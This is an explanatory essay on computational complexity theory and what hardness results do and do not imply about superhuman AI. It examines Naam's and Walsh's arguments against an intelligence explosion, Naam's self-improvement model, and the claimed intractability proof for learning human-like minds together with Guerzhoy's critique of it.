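# What computational hardness does and does not imply for superhuman AI and its oversight

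## What a result about computational hardness states

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem, and how that amount grows with the size of the problem. It grew out of computability theory, which Alan Turing, Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and others founded in the 1930s to determine what a machine can compute at all. In the 1960s researchers turned to what a machine can compute in a reasonable time. Most Internet encryption now depends on the belief that certain problems have no fast solution.

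Writers also use the theory in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some hold that hard problems limit what any machine can achieve, however intelligent it is. Others use it to ask how a weak party, such as a human, could check the work of a much stronger AI. Both groups cite precise and rather narrow theorems, and much of the disagreement is about what those theorems don't cover.

### Problems, instances and running time

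In computational complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions of the same form, and an instance is one of those questions. For example, "Is this number prime?" is a problem, and "Is 91 prime?" is an instance of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that the theory assigns difficulty to problems. It does not assign difficulty to a single instance, because some program solves that instance immediately by just printing the right answer, even if nobody knows which program that is.

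The standard example is 3-SAT, short for satisfiability. An instance consists of some variables, each of which is either true or false, and a list of conditions on them. Each condition mentions up to three variables and requires at least one of them to have a stated value. The question is whether any assignment of true and false meets all the conditions together. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, gives a small instance, which in the variables w, x, y and z reads:

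- w or x or y
- not w, or x, or not y
- w, or not x, or z
- not w, or not y, or not z

Setting w and x to true and y and z to false satisfies all four. Four variables have only 16 possible assignments, so anyone can try them by hand.

With 100 variables there are 2^100 assignments, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tried 10^18 of them every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. But checking one proposed assignment takes a single pass through the list of conditions, which has at most about 1.3 million entries for 100 variables if none are repeated.

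Exhaustive search is not the best available method, though. The PPSZ algorithm, which bears the initials of its inventors Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane, takes the variables in random order. When it reaches a variable, it looks for a small group of the remaining conditions that already forces the value. If it finds one, it fills in that value, and otherwise it flips a coin. Every variable that it fills in without a coin flip halves the number of runs it needs. Where exactly one assignment works, the classical analysis shows that each variable has about a 61% chance of being forced, which leaves around 39 coin flips out of 100. Jiang and Cai (2026), in *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT*, sharpened that analysis slightly and proved a bound of about 1.307^n for 3-SAT with n variables. For 100 variables that comes to roughly 4 × 10^11. (The bound leaves out the cost of each run, which grows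 only polynomially but may be large.)

To compare methods in general, theorists count basic steps. If t(x) is the number of steps that a method takes on input x, its running time is the function

T(n) = the maximum of t(x) over all inputs x of size n.

They then ask how T(n) grows, usually ignoring constant factors. The main distinction is between polynomial growth, such as n^2 or n^3, and exponential growth, such as 2^n or 1.307^n.

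| Variables (n) | n^3 | 1.307^n | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125,000 | 7 × 10^5 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 10^6 | 4 × 10^11 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 200 | 8 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^60 |
| 300 | 2.7 × 10^7 | 8 × 10^34 | 2.0 × 10^90 |

At 10^18 steps a second, 1.307^n steps take less than a microsecond for 100 variables, about two days for 200 and over two billion years for 300. The cleverer method therefore makes an otherwise infeasible 100-variable case easy, but it too becomes infeasible by 300 variables.

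### Finding an answer and checking one

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means at most about n^k steps on an input of size n, for some fixed k. Arithmetic, sorting, finding the shortest route between two points and linear programming (optimizing a quantity under linear constraints) are all in P. The class hardly depends on the kind of computer. Cook notes that a Turing machine, the simple model theorists use in their definitions, can generally simulate more efficient models, though this can take the square or cube of their running time. The square or cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Quantum computers may be an exception for some problems, such as finding the prime factors of a number, but most quantum computing researchers expect that 3-SAT would still take exponential time on them.

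NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time test R such that x is a yes-instance exactly when some certificate y, a string of length at most polynomial in the length of x, passes the test R(x, y). For 3-SAT, the certificate is an assignment that meets all the conditions, and the test is the single pass through the list. Allender, Loui and Regan point out in *Complexity Classes* that NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because a test that can solve the problem by itself can ignore the certificate. Whether every problem in NP is also in P, so that P = NP, is the most famous open question in the field, and most computer scientists believe the answer is no.

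Mathematical proof follows the same pattern. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel considered the task of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in some formal system. A machine can always do this by checking all 2^n or so candidate strings. Each check is quick, but for n = 1,000 there are far too many candidates to get through. Gödel wrote that if a fast method for the whole task existed, machines could take over the mathematician's mental work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses the letter at length.

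The definition of NP requires certificates only for yes-answers. When a 3-SAT formula has no satisfying assignment, there is no obvious short evidence of that. Most theorists conjecture that for some such formulas no short, quickly checkable evidence exists. This conjecture is written NP ≠ coNP, and it would imply P ≠ NP.

In chess generalized to an n × n board, a certificate that White can force a win from a given position would have to give White's reply to every line of play by Black, and the number of lines is exponential. A computer can still decide the question with modest memory, because it can follow one line to the end and then reuse the same memory for the next. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and it includes n × n chess as long as games must end within a polynomial number of moves. Aaronson (2017) points out in *P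 ?= NP* that P lies inside NP and NP inside PSPACE, but that nobody has proved either containment strict, so all three could be the same class. PSPACE matters for oversight because it is the class of problems that interactive proofs can settle. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful party instead of just reading a certificate.

### Reductions and NP-hardness

Nobody has been able to prove that 3-SAT is outside P, so it is called hard only in comparison with other problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone who could solve B quickly could then solve A quickly too, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that a new problem is hard, one has to translate a known hard problem into it. The reverse translation, from the new problem into 3-SAT, shows only that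 the new problem is no harder than 3-SAT.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that 3-SAT is NP-complete, and Leonid Levin independently reached similar results. In outline, the proof starts from the checking procedure of any problem in NP. This procedure is a program, so for inputs of a given size it can be written as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, with the certificate as an unknown input. Each gate gets a variable, and a set of conditions forces that variable to equal the gate's output. For a gate whose output c is "a and b", the conditions are "not c, or a", "not c, or b", and "c, or not a, or not b". A final condition requires the last gate to output true. The resulting list of conditions is satisfiable exactly when some certificate would pass the check.

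A year later Richard Karp showed that 20 other natural problems are NP-complete, among them a version of the travelling salesperson problem, which asks whether any tour of a given set of cities is shorter than a given length. Many hundreds of problems are now known to be NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP.

An NP-hardness proof by reduction from 3-SAT translates arbitrary 3-SAT formulas into instances of the problem in question. Those instances may look nothing like the ones that arise in practice, so the result implies little about how hard the practical ones are. A restricted version of the problem may also be easy. For example, if every condition involves at most two variables, satisfiability is in P and can be decided in linear time.

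Some reductions require answers to several questions about the second problem. Theorists describe these reductions with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step and whose workings nobody can inspect. An oracle can also represent a database or a human's judgement. A result relativizes if it stays true whatever oracle the computation can query. P = NP when computations can query certain oracles, so no argument that relativizes can prove P ≠ NP.

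### Results that need no assumption

Some limits on computation have been proved unconditionally. The oldest concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on its own text as input, ever stops. Suppose a program H always did this correctly. Then we could write a program D that takes a program's text and runs H on it. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it stops exactly when H outputs "runs forever" for D. H is therefore wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption, so no such H can exist. The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm solves every instance correctly, however long it runs.

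The undecidability of the halting problem is also a statement about the whole problem. Many individual programs plainly stop, and a bounded version of the question is decidable, since running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit.

In the 1960s Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns adapted Turing's argument about whether a program ever stops to whether it stops within a given time. Their time hierarchy theorem shows that a computer can solve strictly more problems with sufficiently more time, so P differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Aaronson gives a short proof of this, using the problem of whether a program stops within 2^n steps. Simulating the program solves the problem in exponential time. If a polynomial-time method existed, one could build a program that runs the method on its own code, stops early if the method predicts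 that it won't stop within 2^n steps, and runs forever otherwise, so the method would be wrong either way.

The theorem applies to a few problems that people had already thought about. For example, perfect play in n × n chess provably takes exponential time if games can be of any length. The theorem also shows that in the chain from P through NP and PSPACE to EXP, at least one class is strictly larger than the one before it, but it does not show which.

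### Four qualifications

Unconditional results like these are scarce for the tasks people usually have in mind when they discuss AI, such as planning, scheduling or fitting a neural network. The typical result for these tasks is a proof of NP-hardness. Such a proof concerns the worst case, describes how difficulty grows as inputs become large, and applies to exact answers unless stated otherwise. It supports a conclusion about running time only under an unproved assumption, usually P ≠ NP.

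In worst-case analysis, one slow instance of each size is enough to make a method count as slow, because T(n) is a maximum. The simplex method for linear programming has long been in commercial use, though Allender and colleagues give its running time as about n^3 in most cases and 2^n in some. Average-case hardness is a stronger claim. A problem is hard on average, for a stated distribution of instances, if no algorithm is fast on most of the instances drawn from it. Difficulty depends on the distribution. Random 3-SAT formulas with few conditions per variable almost always have solutions that are easy to find, and those with many conditions are easily seen to have none. The difficulty peaks near 4.27 conditions per variable, or about 427 conditions for 100 variables. Aaronson reports that even very close to that point, an algorithm called survey propagation solves large random formulas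 quickly.

Nobody has derived average-case hardness from P ≠ NP. Cook observes that P could differ from NP even if every NP problem had a polynomial-time algorithm that worked on "most" inputs. Hard instances still matter in practice. Cryptographers deliberately produce them in large numbers, because a cipher is useless if only a few of its messages are hard to decode.

Hardness results describe how running time grows as inputs become large, so strictly speaking they imply nothing about any particular input size. For every fixed n, a machine can handle all inputs of length n in n steps by looking up the answers in an enormous table. Equating "polynomial" with "fast" can also fail at realistic sizes. With n equal to a million, an algorithm that took 1.0000001^n steps would finish almost at once, and one that took n^1000 steps would never finish. Aaronson concedes this but replies that such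 running times are rare. Most of the problems in P that people care about have algorithms with linear, quadratic or cubic running times, and most of those outside P have only algorithms with exponential running times with a base well above 1. This pattern is not a theorem, but it has held for a long time across the problems studied so far.

The theory also omits constant factors. *Complexity no Bar to AI* emphasizes this because two agents can face the same growth curve and still differ greatly in what they get done. How much a faster machine helps depends on the curve. A millionfold speed-up lets exhaustive search handle only 20 more variables in the same time, while a method that takes 1.307^n steps can handle about 52 more.

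A few lower bounds hold at concrete input sizes. Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1974 that any circuit that decides whether formulas of up to 616 symbols in the logic WS1S are valid needs at least 10^123 gates. Even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would fill the known universe. Allender and colleagues discuss this result in their chapter but acknowledge that few bounds of interest give concrete figures like this.

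A problem that is hard to solve exactly can be easy to solve approximately. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. If each condition mentions three different variables, it fails in only one of the eight ways of setting them, so a random assignment meets seven eighths of the conditions on average, or about 374 out of 427. Doing even slightly better may be hard. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that if a polynomial-time algorithm could always beat seven eighths by some fixed margin, however small, on formulas where all the conditions can be met, then P = NP. Accepting an approximate answer therefore helps with some problems, up to some threshold, and finding out whether it helps with a given task takes a separate theorem or experiment.

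The proof that 3-SAT is NP-complete is unconditional, but concluding that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm requires assuming that P ≠ NP. Cook points out that no one has even ruled out a linear-time algorithm for satisfiability. Many published results rest on stronger assumptions, which give sharper conclusions but are more open to refutation. One of the most widely used was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes these algorithms as "slightly subexponential".

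### What an AI can solve and what an overseer can check

Arguments about AI use hardness results to address two questions, the first of which is what an AI can solve. For this question, the relevant resources are the AI's own, and a hardness theorem matters if the AI must solve large, hard instances exactly. Such a theorem does not favour humans over machines. As Aaronson remarks, P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computers and plausibly human brains as well, and a machine bound by the same theorem could still outdo people by using better imperfect methods.

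The other question is what an overseer can check with its own resources once the AI has done its work. An AI that finds a satisfying assignment for a formula with 100 variables may have taken 4 × 10^11 steps or used a method that nobody else understands. Either way, the overseer can check the assignment in one pass through the formula. If the AI reports that no satisfying assignment exists, the overseer has no assignment to check and must either get other evidence from the AI or take its word.

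## The view that hard problems limit what any AI can achieve

In February 2014 the science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that a "hard takeoff" is very unlikely because the problems involved are too hard. In a hard takeoff, an AI designs a more intelligent AI, which designs a still better one in less time, and so on until machines are far more intelligent than humans. The statistician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and many writers call it the Singularity.

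Naam objects in a post that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". His main example is modeling molecules exactly, which requires solving the Schrödinger equation and is intractable for systems with more than a few electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations, and even the fastest and least accurate of these take about N^2 steps for a system of size N. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, and computational chemistry is still hard. Naam extended the point to the design of minds in the same post, and developed this in a second post with graphs for different levels of difficulty. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Dvorsky and Naam's debate on the website io9, Naam applied the point to NP-hard problems, where exponentially more computing power brings "something like linear progress".

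In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) gives six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence, the last being the "computational complexity" argument. He writes that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity," because exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with algorithms whose running time grows faster than exponentially, and no speed-up makes an undecidable problem decidable. He concedes that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases and that AI often manages with heuristics, methods that usually work but carry no guarantee. But he holds that heuristics have limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence will still be unable to solve some classes of problems well, even approximately.

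In a 2018 essay for Scientific American, *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*, Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, and that intelligence is a huge collection of tasks of very different complexity. He concluded that although machines will take over more and more jobs, "an expanding universe of work will remain for humans". This is the weakest version of the argument, because people have no advantage on a problem that is hard for every computer. The writer Gwern Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that Myhrvold's own examples of machine success, chess and Go, are computationally hard in their general form. Myhrvold's examples of machine failure, such as running over rough terrain and reading body language, were difficult for the robots of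 2018, but he cites no theorem showing that they are computationally hard.

Mathematics has since become a poor example of what AI cannot do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists AI results that include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch. By March 2025, Myhrvold was making a different argument. According to Cosmic Log's *Prediction* (2025), he expected AI to reach human level after a few more "miracles", one of which was the ability to create a new abstract concept and reason about it.

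### Two recent versions

*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, uses computational hardness to argue against fears of superintelligence. Its author, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, complains that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", whereas hardness has an exact meaning and applies to every program. The essay concludes that natural problems no program can solve efficiently constrain all AIs, and that "the intractability results don't care how smart they are". It also proposes that people deliberately create more such constraints, as cryptographers do.

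The comparison with cryptography is weaker than it looks, because a cipher is secure only if nearly all of its instances are hard. The essay's examples of natural obstacles are NP-complete problems such as route planning and packing a bag. If P ≠ NP, the theorems guarantee only that some instances of these problems are hard. An AI that plans deliveries has to solve the instances its customers produce, which may not be the hard ones.

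A forum post, *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, gives everyday examples of hard problems, such as scheduling a meeting for a dozen people, seating wedding guests, packing a suitcase, and ordering a list of errands. It predicts that "even superhuman intelligences will struggle with them." It also notes that language models become more accurate when they use more computation on an answer, but that charts of this effect have a logarithmic axis, so each further gain requires multiplying the amount of computation. An exponential search would produce this curve, but other processes could too.

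The post's everyday examples are mostly too small to support its argument. It says that ten errands can be done in about 3.6 million orders, but a computer can check all of these almost instantly. In the comments, the post's author mostly agreed with Gwern's criticisms and described complexity as "a soft limit in some circumstances".

### The argument as numbered premises

None of these writers sets the reasoning out in full. *Complexity no Bar to AI* does so in order to attack it, and in slightly shortened form the reconstruction runs:

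1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse. Examples are route planning, 3-SAT, training neural networks, proving theorems, playing Go and planning under uncertainty.
2. Such tasks can be solved only at small sizes.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger instances than other agents.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly larger rewards.
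5. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small long-term consequences, all AIs together do too.
8. So AI as a whole will have only small long-term consequences.

The conclusion goes well beyond what Naam or Walsh believes. Naam told io9 that he was entirely convinced that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle and would change the world a lot. Walsh predicted in 2016 that AI would reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years. But both deny that AI would undergo runaway self-improvement. Their position requires something like the first three premises, applied to the task of designing a better AI, but not the claim that small advantages never matter.

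### What more computation buys

The third premise gets its force from a short calculation. Suppose a method takes c^n steps on an instance with n variables, and a machine becomes S times faster. In the same time it can now handle k more variables, where

c^(n + k) = S × c^n, so k = log S / log c.

The speed-up adds the same number of variables whatever the starting size n. For exhaustive search, c is 2, so a millionfold speed-up adds log(1,000,000) / log 2, or about 20. For the 1.307^n method for 3-SAT, it adds about 52. For a method that takes n^2 or n^3 steps, the speed-up instead multiplies the size of the instances that can be solved.

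| Extra computation | 2^n steps | 1.307^n steps | n^3 steps | n^2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 more variables | 26 more variables | 10 times the size | 32 times the size |
| 1 million times | 20 more | 52 more | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 10 billion times | 33 more | 86 more | 2,150 times | 100,000 times |
| 1 trillion times | 40 more | 103 more | 10,000 times | 1 million times |

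The 1.307^n method needs about two days for 200 variables at 10^18 steps a second. A machine a million times faster could handle 252 variables in the same time, but 300 would take it about 2,400 years.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, which would make it 10 billion times larger after a decade. Their measure combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient AI algorithms, so counting all of it towards 3-SAT is generous. Even so, ten years of this growth would add only 86 variables to the largest formula that the method is guaranteed to handle in a given time. That is 8 or 9 variables a year, which is the "linear progress" Naam had in mind.

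The calculation is limited in two ways. First, it applies only to exponential running times. In Naam's example, the exact chemical calculation fits that premise, but the approximations take N^2 steps, so a trillion times more computing power lets chemists use them to model systems about a million times larger. Second, the calculation holds the algorithm fixed. In the time that exhaustive search needs for 100 variables, the 1.307^n method can handle about 259. The better algorithm thus added 159 variables, while a millionfold faster computer added 20, and people expect a very capable AI to find better algorithms.

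### Naam's self-improving machine

Naam's best-known calculation applies the same idea to AI design. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N^2, and that a designer supplies effort in proportion to its own intelligence. Let the human team have an intelligence of 1 and the first machine it builds an intelligence of 2. The team's effort was enough for a design of difficulty 2^2 = 4, so in the same time a designer of intelligence A can manage a difficulty of 4A, and its successor has an intelligence of

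N = √(4A).

The first machine, with A = 2, builds one of intelligence 2.83, a gain of 41%. That machine builds one of 3.36, a gain of 19%, and the next gain is 9%. The series approaches but never passes 4, twice the intelligence of the first machine.

According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam's original 2014 post said that the first machine could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. That figure came from dividing by √2 where the calculation calls for multiplying by it. It also can't be right because the machine could at least copy itself. Naam's updated essay has the corrected figures, a gain of 40%, then 19%, and an overall doubling. The correction still doesn't produce a takeoff, but each machine is now more intelligent than the last, though by a shrinking amount. Walsh reaches a similar limit with a different argument. If each generation improves by half as much as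 the one before, the system never more than doubles its intelligence.

The result's significance depends on its assumptions, beginning with the exponent. Naam took the 2 from chemistry "by analogy", and nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing a mind grows. If the effort grows as N^p, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 2^(1/(p − 1)) times the first machine's intelligence. Naam's exponent of 2 allows a doubling, while p = 3 allows a total gain of only 41%. The ceiling rises to a factor of 4 at p = 1.5, 32 at p = 1.2 and 1,024 at p = 1.1, and at p = 1 there is no ceiling. Naam concludes from a reader's graphs of such cases that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty is linear or very close to it. But a thousandfold gain would look much like a takeoff to anyone living through it, even if progress then levelled off. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it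 appears*, an early and friendly reply, compares the whole question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, which multiplies several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

The calculation also assumes that each machine gets the same time and the same computers as the one before, apart from what its own intelligence adds. If the available computing doubled every round, the N^2 model would give intelligences of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, without levelling off. Naam acknowledged in his second post that the graphs leave out the new hardware that becomes available over time. His favourite real example is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processors to design better processors. He observes that the company never took off and that the time its chips took to double in power stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence against a sudden explosion. But a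 constant doubling time is exponential growth, which the fixed-resource model rules out, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of self-improving AI, notes that Moore's law needed ever more labour and capital to keep going.

A less obvious assumption is that every machine designs its successor from scratch. Suppose instead that it keeps the existing design and works only on the improvement, so that getting from A to N requires an effort of N^2 − A^2. The total effort used by the time intelligence reaches A is then A^2. Since new effort arrives at a rate proportional to A, A rises at a constant rate. This is the case r = 0 in the standard equation that the 2026 study discusses, dA/dt = kA^r. Growth in a straight line is far from an explosion, so Naam's conclusion that there is no takeoff still holds, but intelligence is no longer capped at a doubling.

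All of this assumes a single scale on which one mind can be "twice as intelligent" as another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that no such scale exists, because researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and even an agreed ranking of AI systems would not determine what numbers to give them. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard player rating. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Walsh raises the same objection to predictions of exponential growth. It applies equally to Naam's ceiling, because squaring the scale would turn his doubling into a quadrupling without changing the machines.

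Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for runaway AI progress rests on growth assumptions with too little support. Naam's exponent has the same problem, since it is no better supported than his opponents' numbers.

### Which premises are theorems

Part of the view holds without any unproven assumption. The proof that perfect play in n × n chess takes exponential time covers every deterministic program, including programs that no human could understand or invent. It also covers self-improvement, because a program that rewrites itself without outside help is still one program, and the bound applies to all its steps from the start. Nobody has ruled out a fast randomized or quantum method for n × n chess that occasionally errs, though theorists generally expect that none exists. Such methods are ruled out for some harder problems, such as deciding formulas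 in the logic WS1S. That takes longer than any fixed stack of exponentials, and an ordinary computer can simulate randomized and quantum machines with at most an exponential slowdown. Walsh's remark about undecidable problems also holds without any unproven assumption.

The first premise is about different problems, and it combines theorems with a guess. It is a theorem that the general travelling salesperson problem is NP-hard. The guess is that most of what an agent needs to do consists of such problems, in sizes and forms that are actually hard and with no acceptable substitute for an exact answer. This is an empirical claim, and nobody has surveyed the tasks to check it.

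For NP-hard problems, the second premise depends on P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP would not be enough to establish it. P ≠ NP rules out a polynomial-time method for all instances, but it allows running times that grow only a little faster than any polynomial, and it doesn't imply that typical instances are hard. Solvers already handle some NP-hard instances with more than a million variables. Theorems support Walsh's reply that heuristics have limits too, such as Håstad's result on satisfying more than seven eighths of the conditions in a 3-SAT formula, but these also assume P ≠ NP and concern the worst case.

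The third premise follows for agents that use the same exponential-time algorithm and differ only in computing power. For agents with different algorithms, it is an empirical guess, and the history of 3-SAT is evidence against it. The remaining premises concern rewards, long-term consequences and the combined effect of many AIs, and complexity theory has no theorems about these. Naam offers some evidence of diminishing returns outside computing, such as the exponentially slowing progress of drug development, but this evidence comes from economic history and would be just as relevant if P equalled NP.

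Everyone in the dispute can accept that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues say so in a report that takes superintelligence seriously, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. The disagreement is about how far above human ability the limits lie. Walsh says there is no reason to think humans are close to the limits and little reason to think the limits must be far away. A sceptic would need a hardness result about building intelligence itself to place the limits near the human level, and neither Naam nor Walsh has one. The best-known attempt at such a result is a theorem about learning from human data.

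## The claim that learning a human-like mind is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that training a machine on human behaviour cannot feasibly produce a human-like or human-level mind. The paper assumes that the mind is a kind of computer, but argues that something can be computable in principle and still be far out of practical reach. It disputes the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI with human-level ability across all domains, is inevitable and close.

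### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof, called the Ingenia theorem, is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who must find a program that behaves roughly as people do. Dr. Ingenia can draw samples of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation and something a person did in it. The samples contain no errors or bias, and Dr. Ingenia can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

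To make this precise, the authors write each situation s as a string of n bits and each behaviour as a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is then:

- Given: a number K, and a way of sampling from a distribution D of situations and behaviours.
- Task: with probability at least δ(n), find a program of length at most K whose output A(s), for a random situation s from D, satisfies

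Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The functions δ and ε only have to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and take n = 100 and d = 2. Dr. Ingenia then succeeds if one attempt in 10,000 produces a program that is right 50.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia is also guaranteed that a suitable program exists. The bar is deliberately low because, if even this task is intractable, building a real human-like AI should be harder still.

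### The reduction

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to human behaviour. Its data are pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. An instance comes with a size limit k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x perfectly.
2. No program of size at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

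With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the edge over guessing in case 2 is at most 1/2^100, or about 8 × 10^−31. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which case holds is NP-hard, even though one case allows perfect prediction and the other allows practically none. The problem therefore has no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, unless every problem in NP has one.

Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time, and use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

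1. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Give its samples to M as if each x were a situation and each y a behaviour, with K = k.
2. M returns a program. Test it on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program does non-negligibly better than chance, answer "case 1". Otherwise answer "case 2".

In case 1 a perfect program exists, so each run of M has a probability of at least δ(n) of returning a program that beats chance. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the chance that 100,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 22,000. In case 2 no program of the permitted size does noticeably better than chance, so M can't return one. The number of runs and tests is polynomial, so the procedure would be a fast algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance. Under the usual assumption about NP, Hirahara's theorem rules out such an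 algorithm, so M cannot exist.

The authors conclude from this that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an astronomical amount of resources, and that any AI built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that makes errors in exponentially many situations. They think the result also covers single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, because these too must work in an unlimited range of situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, since a tractable way to make the pieces and join them would be a tractable way to make the whole. They argue that more critical tests would show an apparently human-like AI to be a decoy.

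### Every distribution or only the human one

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D means the distribution of human situations and behaviour in the informal argument, but any distribution a program can sample from in polynomial time in the proof. The appendix requires M to work "regardless of the distribution".

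The reduction breaks down at step 1 if M is only a learner of human behaviour. The samples there come from an artificial problem, and a method that learns well from human data might learn nothing from them. It would then fail to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. With the broader definition the proof can go through, as Guerzhoy accepts, but it then establishes a different statement from the one in the paper's abstract:

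- The theorem: for every efficient learner, there is some distribution on which it fails.
- The claim about AI: on the distribution of human behaviour, every efficient learner fails.

The theorem is a worst-case result about a problem in which each instance is a whole distribution. Human behaviour is only one such distribution, so the theorem doesn't show that it is hard to learn. Guerzhoy compares inferring that it does to calling a particular satisfiability formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, when the formula might have only two variables per condition and be easy to solve. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some efficiently computable functions can't be learned efficiently from examples.

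Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out learning tasks that are known to be learnable. Nothing in the argument depends on the behaviour being human, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they depict. The argument would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. A defender could object that these photographs have a limited size, while the theorem is about what happens as n grows. That objection doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's other example, telling images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. A program can do this for images of any size by averaging the pixels, and the task is plainly learnable.

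The same mistake undermines the idea that Dr. Ingenia's task is no harder than real AI development. Clean data and a low bar for success make the task easier, but having to handle every efficiently sampleable distribution makes it harder. Nobody has shown that the simplifications outweigh this requirement.

The bar is also so low that AI-by-Learning is almost certainly easy on real human data. Suppose that human behaviour is easy to predict in 1% of situations, such as when someone asks what two plus two is. A program that gets those right and otherwise guesses between two behaviours is right 50.5% of the time. If the easy situations remain 1% of the total as n grows, that margin of half a percentage point over chance satisfies the formal definition. Van Rooij and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that existing AIs fail even this standard, although meeting it is nowhere near having a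 human mind.

### What a repaired proof would need

A proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical description of that behaviour, because a reduction would have to turn instances of a known hard problem into situations and responses that people might produce. Efficient sampling is much too weak a condition. Guerzhoy points out that it admits distributions in which people constantly utter ungrammatical strings. Real behaviour has a lot of structure. The moves of human chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess. The definition would also have to separate "human-like" from "human-level", which the 2024 paper treats together. Chess programs beat every human player without choosing moves the way people do, so even a valid proof that machines can't imitate people would not rule out superhuman ability.

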